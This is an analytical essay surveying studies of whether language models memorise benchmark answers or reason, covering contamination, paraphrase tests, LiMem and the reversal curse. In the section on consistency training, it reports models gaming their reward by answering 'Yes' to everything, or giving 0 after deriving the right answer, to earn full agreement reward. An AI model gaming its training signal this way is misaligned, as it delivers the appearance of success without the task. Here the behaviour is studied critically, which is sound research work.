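For MMLU, both the questions and the answer options were reworded. A model trained on Chinese translations of both instead still scored 80.9 percent on the English originals. The comparison between trained and untrained Llama models isn't perfectly even, because the untrained models saw five worked examples before each question and the trained ones saw none, but that difference can hardly explain a rise from 28.7 to 95.3 percent.

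These results undermine rewording as a test for memorisation. The models had trained on one wording of a question and could answer another, so new wording does not guarantee that the question is new to the model. A tester who reworded the GSM8K problems again would probably see little or no drop, though this is an inference, because Yang and colleagues measured only the original wording. If Llama 2 13B scored 95.3 percent on the new wording, as it did on the original, it would have answered both versions correctly for at least 90.6 percent of the problems. A drop can also come from sensitivity to wording, so neither a drop nor the lack of one is good evidence about memorisation unless the tester knows what was in the training data.

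To answer the original question from a reworded copy, a model has to connect the two versions somehow, as the sorted table connects two orders. It might recognise that they mean the same thing, or it might equally recognise Janet, her ducks and the number 16, and produce the answer that goes with them. Either way, a model that couldn't solve the problem unaided would give consistent and correct answers to it.

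The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from recalling particular answers. It had no set of questions whose rewordings were new to the models, so some of the gain may have come from practice at that type of problem.

### Duplicates in real training data

Yang and colleagues deliberately added most of their reworded questions to training data, but they also found rewordings of HumanEval problems in several public datasets. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did a larger search for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data.

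To find duplicates, a program first converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar content. It used the embeddings to find the closest matches to each test problem, up to 100 in each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each match was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash accepted. The researchers found at least one duplicate for 76 percent of problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short exercises for beginners.

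The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and it would be strange if a large collection of code didn't contain one. (The version that the search found, written in C, gives the wrong volume, because C treats 4/3 as a division of whole numbers and rounds it down to 1.)

The paper also counts much more than reworded questions as duplicates. A training item counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing every 0 with 1 and every 1 with −1 turns the exercise into the training problem, but noticing this takes some skill.

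The researchers had a model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type. Of the CodeForces pairs, 63 percent were differently stated problems with the same algorithm, and 27 percent were near-verbatim copies, paraphrases or translations, including translations into other programming languages. For MBPP, the shares were 43 and 30 percent. The share of CodeForces problems with a reworded copy in the training data may therefore be well below 76 percent.

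Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they sampled only part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates that they had identified by hand. In the MBPP checks, the judge also accepted about 5 percent of pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated matches would almost always include a false duplicate. The MBPP result doesn't depend on such errors, because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90 percent of the problems. For CodeForces that share was only 28 percent, but the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-checked sample.

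Standard filters caught very few of these duplicates. The researchers reproduced the filtering methods described in several model releases, including those for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 itself, and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The best single method removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent of those pairs and 0.6 percent of the MBPP pairs. Like the filters in the 2023 study, most of these methods look for shared text, so they miss rewordings.

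(Filtering had also missed something more basic. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which its developers had reported a score. They have since fixed the error.)

### Gains on problems without duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran training experiments, because finding duplicates doesn't show that they affect scores. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the problems in one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. A model that had merely stored answers should improve only on the half it had trained on.

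MuSR is a set of 250 murder mysteries in which the model has to pick the murderer from two suspects. Olmo 3 started at 66.0 percent. After training on exact copies of one half of the set, it scored 87.9 percent on that half and 87.3 percent on the other. Training on semantic duplicates, such as a newly written story with the same logical structure, gave almost the same scores, about 86 to 88 percent on both halves.

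Some of this improvement came from good worked solutions to the mysteries, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written for every training problem. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, the trained models scored about 82 percent.

The other benchmarks gave more mixed results. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and only 2.4 on the other, which is close to pure recall. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered set lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. The earlier leak of ZebraLogic puzzles also means many of the supposedly unseen ones weren't new to the model.

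A further experiment used fewer duplicates. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by versions of MuSR problems, with four duplicates for each of the 125 problems in one half. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Training data | Half with duplicates (%) | Other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
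| Olmo 3 7B | No duplicates | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| | Exact copies | 75.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | No duplicates | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| | Exact copies | 99.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No duplicates | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| | Exact copies | 100.0 | 75.0 |

Training Qwen3.5 on exact copies of half the problems raised its score on the other half from 63 to 75 percent, although it had seen no version of those problems. It scored 100 percent on the copied half, and the 25-point difference between the halves is probably due to recall. Olmo 3 gained nothing on the other half from exact copies. Its 11-point gain from semantic duplicates came partly from a fall in the comparison model's score, from 57.4 percent after five passes to 51.0 percent after ten.

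This dose may not be as realistic as the paper claims. The researchers estimated the rate from MBPP, where 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. They then applied that rate to each of 125 MuSR problems at once, although their search had found no duplicates for MuSR. As a result, one training example in twenty was a version of a MuSR problem. The experiment is better evidence that such training can raise scores than that it has raised any particular model's scores.

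### Shallow generalisation

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, in which gains extend to unseen problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The models improved on mysteries they had never seen in any form, so they weren't only recalling answers. But if the gains don't carry over to related benchmarks, the models haven't become better at reasoning in general. A program built the MuSR stories from logical trees with recurring branches for means, motive and opportunity. The models may have learned how those stories work, although the experiments don't identify what they learned.

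The table that fills its own gaps is a rough equivalent in arithmetic. It answers sums it has never stored, so it does more than look them up. It passes every swap test within its range, but it needs a stored answer nearby, so it would be useless for 20-digit numbers. Likewise, a model that had learned how MuSR mysteries work would solve a new mystery and its reworded version equally well, but a consistency test on MuSR would not show how far the skill extends.

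This makes it harder to treat lookup and grasp as the only two possibilities. If grasping a relation means applying it to unseen cases, a model can succeed on cases close to its training data and fail on distant ones. The paper also mentions a view of language models as "approximate retrieval", where some answers are blends of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. On that view, memorised lookup is the extreme case in which one document gets all the weight.

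The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker than the evidence that they occurred. The case for shallowness depends on the control benchmarks, the related tests on which scores were supposed to stay flat. For MuSR, the researchers used another set of detective stories, TrueDetective. Olmo 3 scored 28.3 percent on it before training, when guessing would give about 24 percent, and a test that is far too hard for a model won't show a modest improvement in its reasoning. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles, so there was little reason to expect a change.

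HumanEval was a much closer match for MBPP, since both are sets of programming problems. After Olmo 3 trained on semantic duplicates of MBPP, its HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend that others choose controls on which the model scores well above chance.

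They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the closest non-duplicate texts in its training data and saw no substantial gain. They conclude that duplication itself drives the improvement. This doesn't follow for the unseen half of MuSR. The search found nothing resembling a MuSR problem, so the closest texts can't have been much like one. New mysteries of the same type that duplicated no test problem might have worked just as well, in which case the models improved on the unseen half because they had practised similar problems.

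A better control might keep the problem and change only its vocabulary. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) did this with puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle states who is directly in front of whom, in jumbled order, and asks about the two people at the ends. GPT-4.1 answered 93.1 percent correctly. When the same puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind", it answered 70.9 percent correctly and answered "yes" 78 percent of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. GPT-4.1 could solve most of the puzzles in the familiar vocabulary, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Nobody has shown that contamination caused it, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with "left" and "right".

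A tester can also make the line in these puzzles too long for any table of answers to cover. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered both the original puzzle and an equivalent version correctly only 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.0 percent for four people. But length doesn't rule out shortcuts, as Jiang and Zhai point out. The person at the front is in front of somebody in every sentence that mentions them, so a single sentence is enough to answer the question.

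Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection to their whole project that shallow generalisation may not matter much in practice if developers can bring every common task into the training data. They reply that even very good interpolation between known examples may not amount to handling new kinds of problem. They also warn against concluding that their results debunk language models, because a gain with several possible causes can still be real.

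### Training a model to agree

Duplicates can enter training data by accident, but developers also train models for consistency on purpose. For example, a doctor who asks whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung should get the same answer however the question is phrased. However, the quickest way for a model to become consistent is to give answers that don't depend on the question.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) first trained MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about medical images, with a penalty for any change in its probabilities of "yes" and "no" between two phrasings of a question. The penalty is zero whenever the probabilities match, even if the answer is wrong. The model learned to say "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

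They then added a penalty for wrong answers. The model became far more consistent but no better at reading chest X-rays. Out of 158 questions, the number it answered differently under two phrasings fell from 23 to 7, while the number it answered correctly went from 133 to 130. If accuracy was about the same on both phrasings, agreement corrected for accuracy rose from roughly 0.45 to 0.85.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested a similar idea on systems that search for documents before answering. During training, the model answered several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers rewarded it when its answers resembled one another. For some tests they used no answer key. In the tests with long answers, they added a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model, to discourage it from giving the same response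 to every question. The table compares the results of both studies.

| Test | Reward or penalty based on right answers | Agreement before and after (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | yes | 85.4 → 95.6 | 84.2 → 82.3 |
| X-rays from another collection | yes | 86.4 → 92.2 | 66.4 → 69.4 |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | no | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61 → 59 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | no | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74 → 78 |
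| TriviaQA (short answers) | no | 73.0 → 79.0 | 58 → 59 |

Agreement rose by 6 to 10 points in every row, while accuracy rose or fell by at most 4 points. The TriviaQA accuracy counts an answer as right if it contains the correct name or phrase anywhere. The share of answers that matched the answer key exactly rose much more, from 42.0 to 51.5 percent. Most of that gain probably came from the model dropping extra words, since it gave the right information only slightly more often.

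Consistency training can still be useful. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose to 68 percent when the researchers rewarded both agreement and right answers, compared with 60.4 percent when they rewarded only right answers. Practice on several paraphrases of a question may help a model learn the answer. But the researchers caution that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one.

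Related experiments reward a model when its answer matches the majority of its own answers to the same question. They show what can happen when agreement is the only goal, though they don't involve equivalent forms of a question. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's answers to competition mathematics problems rose much faster under this reward than under training with the right answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward eventually rose sharply while accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text and then give almost the same final answer to every question.

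*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an especially clear example. Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given strength. It correctly derived 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the top speed of a wheel, it again derived the right result and answered 0. All of its attempts at each problem agreed, so it received the full reward both times.

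## Changing a question so that its right answer changes

A model that answers 0 to every question will look perfectly consistent if the test only makes changes that keep the right answer the same. Testers can fix this by including an answer-changing edit, a small edit to a question that gives it a different correct answer. For example, a tester can ask 47 + 38 and then 47 + 39, which changes the right answer from 85 to 86. A model that recites 85 for anything resembling 47 + 38 will get 38 + 47 right but 47 + 39 wrong.

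The table shows what can happen after a model has correctly answered 85 to 47 + 38.

| | The model keeps its answer | The model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edit preserves the right answer (38 + 47) | 85, which is right. The model may be reciting, calculating or using the relation. | Any other number, which is wrong. The model may have slipped or stored only one order. |
| The edit changes the right answer (47 + 39) | 85, which is wrong. The model may be reciting a stored answer. | 86, which is right, or a third number, which is wrong but isn't the stored answer. |

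A test that uses only answer-preserving changes never reaches the bottom row, so it can't expose a model that recites.

Even so, an answer-changing edit detects only loose recall, in which a model matches a question to a similar one it has seen. The table of 10,000 sums has its own entry for 47 + 39, so it would return 86 and pass. A calculator would pass too. Passing suggests that the model's answer depends on the part of the question that changed, but it isn't evidence that the model understands commutativity.

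### Knights and Knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, made both kinds of edit to Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The task is to work out who is which from what they say.

In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob would be either a knight making a false statement or a knave making a true one, and neither is possible. So Oliver is a knight, which means his statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

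The researchers' program can change a single word, so that Oliver says Jacob is a knight. Oliver is still a knight, for the same reason, but now Jacob is one too. They call this a leaf edit, because a statement's logic can be drawn as a tree with its basic claims as the leaves. A statement edit replaces everything one person says. For example, Oliver might say that if he is a knight then Jacob is a knight, which also makes both of them knights.

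Another program, the solver, finds the right answers by trying every possible assignment of roles. It accepts an assignment only if each person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. Two people have 4 possible assignments and eight people have 256, so this takes almost no time. The researchers kept only puzzles with exactly one solution, and each answer-changing edit had to produce a puzzle with a single, different solution. Nobody therefore had to judge whether an edit had changed the answer, which is an advantage over edits written by a language model.

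Their language edits don't change the puzzle's logic. They give the characters unusual names such as Zephyr, reorder the statements, or replace knights and knaves with another pair such as saints and sinners. They can also flip the roles, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie. Xie and colleagues class the flip as a language edit because the same people are still lying. But it swaps the labels in the right answer, making Oliver the knave and Jacob the knight, so a model that recites the original answer will fail this edit too.

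### A score for memorisation

The researchers combined accuracy and consistency into a memorisation score called LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of a model's solved puzzles that it also solves after an edit. Consistency here means being right both times, not giving the same answer. LiMem is the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those after the edit, its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.5 and its LiMem is 0.45.

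Without accuracy in the formula, a model that guessed one puzzle in 100 correctly and failed the edited version would get the highest possible score for memorisation. Including accuracy lowers its score to 0.01. A low score can therefore come from low accuracy as well as from reasoning, so it is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high. Before any extra training, GPT-4o-mini solved about 1 percent of eight-person puzzles, so its score on them could not exceed about 0.01, even if it had memorised every answer it got right.

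### What happened when models trained on the puzzles

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, training a separate copy for each puzzle size. They used 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people. Some copies saw only puzzles and answers, while others also saw worked reasoning. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles. LiMem reached about 50 percent on eight-person training puzzles. It was lower on smaller puzzles, and generally lower for changes to the wording than for changes to the logic.

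Flipping the roles was the exception and gave Llama 3 8B a score of about 80 percent. The models got almost no flipped puzzles right, so this score is close to Llama's accuracy on the original training puzzles. The researchers suspect that the models expect knights to be truthful and ignore the new definition. A person in a hurry might do the same, so the score is poor evidence of memorisation, and the researchers treat it as a side result.

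The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually raised accuracy on other sizes. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without worked reasoning, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. There are about 10^24 possible puzzles of that size, so it can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them.

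As training went on, LiMem rose, even though the models failed a smaller share of their solved puzzles after an edit. This can happen because LiMem also increases with accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 20 to 90 percent while the share failed after an edit falls from 80 to 50 percent, LiMem rises from 0.16 to 0.45. The researchers conclude that the models learned to reason while they memorised.

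In another experiment, every training answer was wrong about at least one person. Llama still improved on new puzzles, which it could not have done by reciting those answers. Most of the wrong answers probably had some roles right, so the model could still learn from them. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all of its training answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

### How high the score can go without memorisation

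A model that has memorised nothing can still have a LiMem well above zero. As with the swapped sums, if it solves each version independently with probability *a*, the chance that it gets only the original right is

a(1 − a).

This is about 0.05 at 95 percent accuracy and 0.16 at 80 percent, and it peaks at 0.25 at 50 percent. If there are two edits and the model must solve both edited versions to count as consistent, the peak rises to 0.38.

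Xie and colleagues also reported some memorisation in models they had not trained. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none of these solved more than 70 percent of two-person puzzles. At that accuracy, ordinary unreliability would produce a score of 0.21.

The score of about 50 percent on eight-person puzzles is too high for this explanation. It means the model did much better on the original puzzles than on the edited versions. The program builds both from the same kinds of statement, so the two should be about equally hard, and memorisation is the most likely reason for the gap.

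On five-person and eight-person puzzles, the consistency ratio was higher for puzzles outside the training data than for training puzzles. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the training puzzles, because a model can answer a memorised puzzle correctly without being able to solve similar ones. On three-person puzzles, the two ratios were about the same, so those scores may mostly reflect unreliability.

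The researchers also tried to predict which solved puzzles a model would still solve after an edit, using only the text of the puzzles, the worked solutions and the model's responses. Given one puzzle that GPT-4o-mini still solved and one that it didn't, the best predictor told them apart 63 percent of the time when the model had been trained on answers and 79 percent when it had been trained on worked reasoning, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, length was one of the useful clues, so the predictor may have been finding harder puzzles rather than memorised ones.

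### Comparing two kinds of training

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used LiMem to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted puzzles and a program rewarded right answers. Fine-tuning instead trained the model on its own shortest correct attempts. It slightly raised accuracy on unseen puzzles, while LiMem rose quickly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, while LiMem hardly rose or even fell. The paper concludes that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

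Reinforcement learning did generalise, since training on puzzles with three to seven people raised the model's accuracy on eight-person puzzles from 1 to 67 percent. But the LiMem results could follow from accuracy alone. A model that has memorised nothing scores 0.16 at both 20 and 80 percent accuracy, and 0.24 at 40 percent. A method that raises accuracy from 20 to 40 percent would therefore appear to cause memorisation, while a better method that raises it from 20 to 80 percent would not.

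(Accuracy on these puzzles also seems to depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI's o1 solved 86 percent of eight-person puzzles according to Xie and colleagues in 2024, but a version of it solved only 20 percent according to *Logic-RL*.)

### Looking for the original answer

LiMem treats all wrong answers to an edited puzzle alike, although repeating the original answer is much better evidence of recitation than giving a different wrong answer. Later studies have checked directly whether models repeat the original answer.

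Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, changed questions from HotpotQA, a set that models answer using supplied documents. GPT-4o rewrote each question to contradict the original. Some of the new questions had no answer, so the models could reply "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40 percent of the contradictory questions, which the researchers attribute to memory.

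However, the unchanged documents still supported the original answer, so a model that misread the new question could have taken that answer from them. The researchers also asked the original questions without documents, which shows how many each model could answer from memory.

| Model | Original questions answered without documents (%) | Original answer given to contradictory questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
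| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 | 37 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 13 |

There is no sign that the models that could answer the most original questions without documents also repeated the most answers, although they should have if the repeated answers came from memory. GPT-4o could answer more of the originals this way than any other model in the table, but it repeated relatively few answers. Phi-4 repeated the original answer to 34 percent of the contradictory questions but could answer only 27 percent of the originals without documents. Some of the repeated answers probably came from misreading.

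In the same study, when GPT-4o reworded the HotpotQA questions without changing their answers, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose from 60 to 63 percent. Testing only with edits that preserve the answer would have given no reason to suspect this model, which repeated the original answer most often.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, avoided the problem with documents by using school-level maths problems in 11 languages. They had found that models could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning, and wanted to know whether the models had worked out those answers internally or remembered them. They took the problems that a model had answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts without written reasoning, and either changed one number so that the answer changed or paraphrased the problem. These are the results in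 English for three versions of DeepSeek-R1, in percent.

| Model size | Original answer after a number changed, no written reasoning | The same, with written reasoning | Right after a paraphrase, no written reasoning | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 14 billion | 27 | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| 32 billion | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |

In every language, every model gave the original answer less often when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked them out again.

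If anything, these results overstate memorisation, and the researchers accept that their figures are an upper limit. They counted a problem if the model gave the original answer in any of ten attempts. A model that gave it on 3.5 percent of attempts, independently, would give it at least once for 30 percent of the problems. About 10 percent of the edits also left the right answer unchanged, which could account for half of the 20 percent recorded for the largest model when it wrote out its reasoning.

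### Edited questions may be harder

The main difficulty with all these tests is that an edited question may be harder or less familiar than the original, so a model could get it wrong without having memorised anything.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran into this problem with 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a version with indirect reference, which describes something instead of naming it, so "Lincoln" might become "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation". Across six models, accuracy averaged 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent with indirect reference.

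The paper attributes this to reliance on familiar wording. But a model must first identify Lincoln from the indirect reference, so the question also tests that extra knowledge. Both edits also preserve the right answer, so neither can show whether a model would keep reciting a memorised answer after a change that made it wrong.

The sample is also very small. The largest drops, 19.8 points in both law and ethics, come from about 17 questions per subject, so they amount to three or four questions per model. The paper also reports two different averages for the original questions, 61.5 and 66.0 percent. The second would make the overall drop 11.5 points instead of 7. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model that did not do worse with indirect reference.

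(DeepSeek-R1 got only 29 percent of the original questions right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The paper explains this as an unusual form of memorisation. Since the same model solved 81 percent of the puzzles in *Logic-RL*, a fault in collecting its answers seems more likely.)

If the edit makes a question easier, extra difficulty can't explain a drop in accuracy. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, until every chameleon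 is maroon.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent, while o3, the least affected, fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. Human reviewers found material from the famous puzzles in many of the models' solutions. In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 reached a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly.

To check whether the models could handle the easy logic, the researchers moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings, such as football fans who change teams instead of chameleons that change colour. All nine models in this comparison did better in the new settings than with the famous wording. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 52 percent instead of 33, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle had apparently misled it. o3 scored 80 percent instead of 75, a difference of about three puzzles, which could easily be chance.

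A model may also detect the change but reject it as unintended. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the edited version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so there are never more than two. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and gave the usual sequence. This mistake isn't quite recitation, because the model considered the edited version before rejecting it. People also sometimes assume that a famous puzzle with one odd detail has been misquoted. Some of the study's other edits allowed several plausible answers, so the researchers added instructions, such as to find the simplest valid solution.

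In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people to check how hard the edited questions were. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 percent on the riddles and 50.7 percent on the edited versions. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5 percent on the riddles and 80.5 percent on the edited versions. In about nine out of ten of their errors on the edited versions, the models answered as if there were a trick.

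The researchers also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. This pattern can't easily be explained by the edited riddles being harder, so it is some of the best evidence that stored answers cause this kind of failure.

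Some edited riddles are not fair questions, though. "What is not full of holes and can still hold water?" has many right answers. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and the most accurate of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest drop, so stronger models that reason at length may do considerably better.

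## Teaching part of a relation and testing the rest

Testers can avoid guessing what a model has memorised by choosing what it learns. They can teach it A = B, keep B = A out of its training, and then test it on B = A. If the model gets this right, it can't be recalling that statement. A and B should be invented names, because the model may already have seen a real fact stated in both orders. Arithmetic tests can replace digits with letters for a similar reason.

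### What follows from three taught pairs

Equality is an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties:

- Reflexivity: everything equals itself, so A = A.
- Symmetry: if A = B, then B = A.
- Transitivity: if A = B and B = C, then A = C.

Four items make 16 ordered pairs. A model that learns three of them can derive the other 13.

| How the model gets the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
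| Taught | A = B, B = C, C = D |
| Reflexivity | A = A, B = B, C = C, D = D |
| Symmetry | B = A, C = B, D = C |
| Transitivity | A = C, B = D, A = D |
| Symmetry and transitivity together | C = A, D = B, D = A |

A model trained on both A = B and B = A could pass a consistency test by memorising each statement, like an entry in the complete addition table, without deriving either from the other.

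### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 of the facts, and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then asked about each fact in both directions, using new wordings. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model.

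| Order in training | Right when the question keeps that order (%) | Right when the question reverses it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When given a description, models of every size assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers left these facts out of the test.

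The models did far better when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed between 97 and 100 percent of the facts. This was easy because the fact came just before the question, so the model could copy the name. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by putting the whole set of facts in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash and scoring the right name against three wrong ones. The model was still right almost every time.

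After fine-tuning on the same facts, Gemini scored close to zero, although guessing would give 25 percent. It always chose names it had learned to give as answers in training, whatever the description. Some of the reversal failure may therefore come from a habit of giving certain names. But habit alone doesn't easily explain why GPT-3 was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one.

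Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Perhaps few of the texts in it mention the parent first.

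More recent models also do worse on reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the preceding text. They did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text, unless the question was multiple-choice. The researchers conclude that the models have stored these facts but have trouble retrieving them.

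That seems right, but a multiple-choice question also makes reversal unnecessary, because it shows the model every candidate and the model can check each one in the direction it learned. Reasoning before answering helped especially with reversed questions, perhaps because the model can then generate candidates and check them in the same way.

### Causes and remedies

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model to continue text like "A is B" makes it more likely to predict B after A. The reversed question requires the model to predict A after B, which that sentence doesn't train it to do.

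Models can still learn reversal. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained models from scratch on facts about thousands of made-up entities. The models saw some facts in both directions and others in only one. When each entity had its own single symbol, the models usually ranked the right answer to an untaught reversal first or close to it. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it is always second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. By the working definition used here, these models had largely grasped the relation.

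When the entities had two-part names, such as a first name and surname, standard models got none of the reversals right. Wang and Sun suggest that a model may represent a name differently when it is in the input than when the model is predicting it, and that learning about one person may interfere with what the model has learned about others with similar names. Models redesigned to reduce both problems did much better, which supports this explanation.

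The simplest remedy is to teach both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, with names kept intact. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals of the training facts, then added these to the training data. Both methods greatly improved performance on reversed questions. But the models were also trained in the reverse direction, so their success doesn't show that they derived the reversed facts from the originals.

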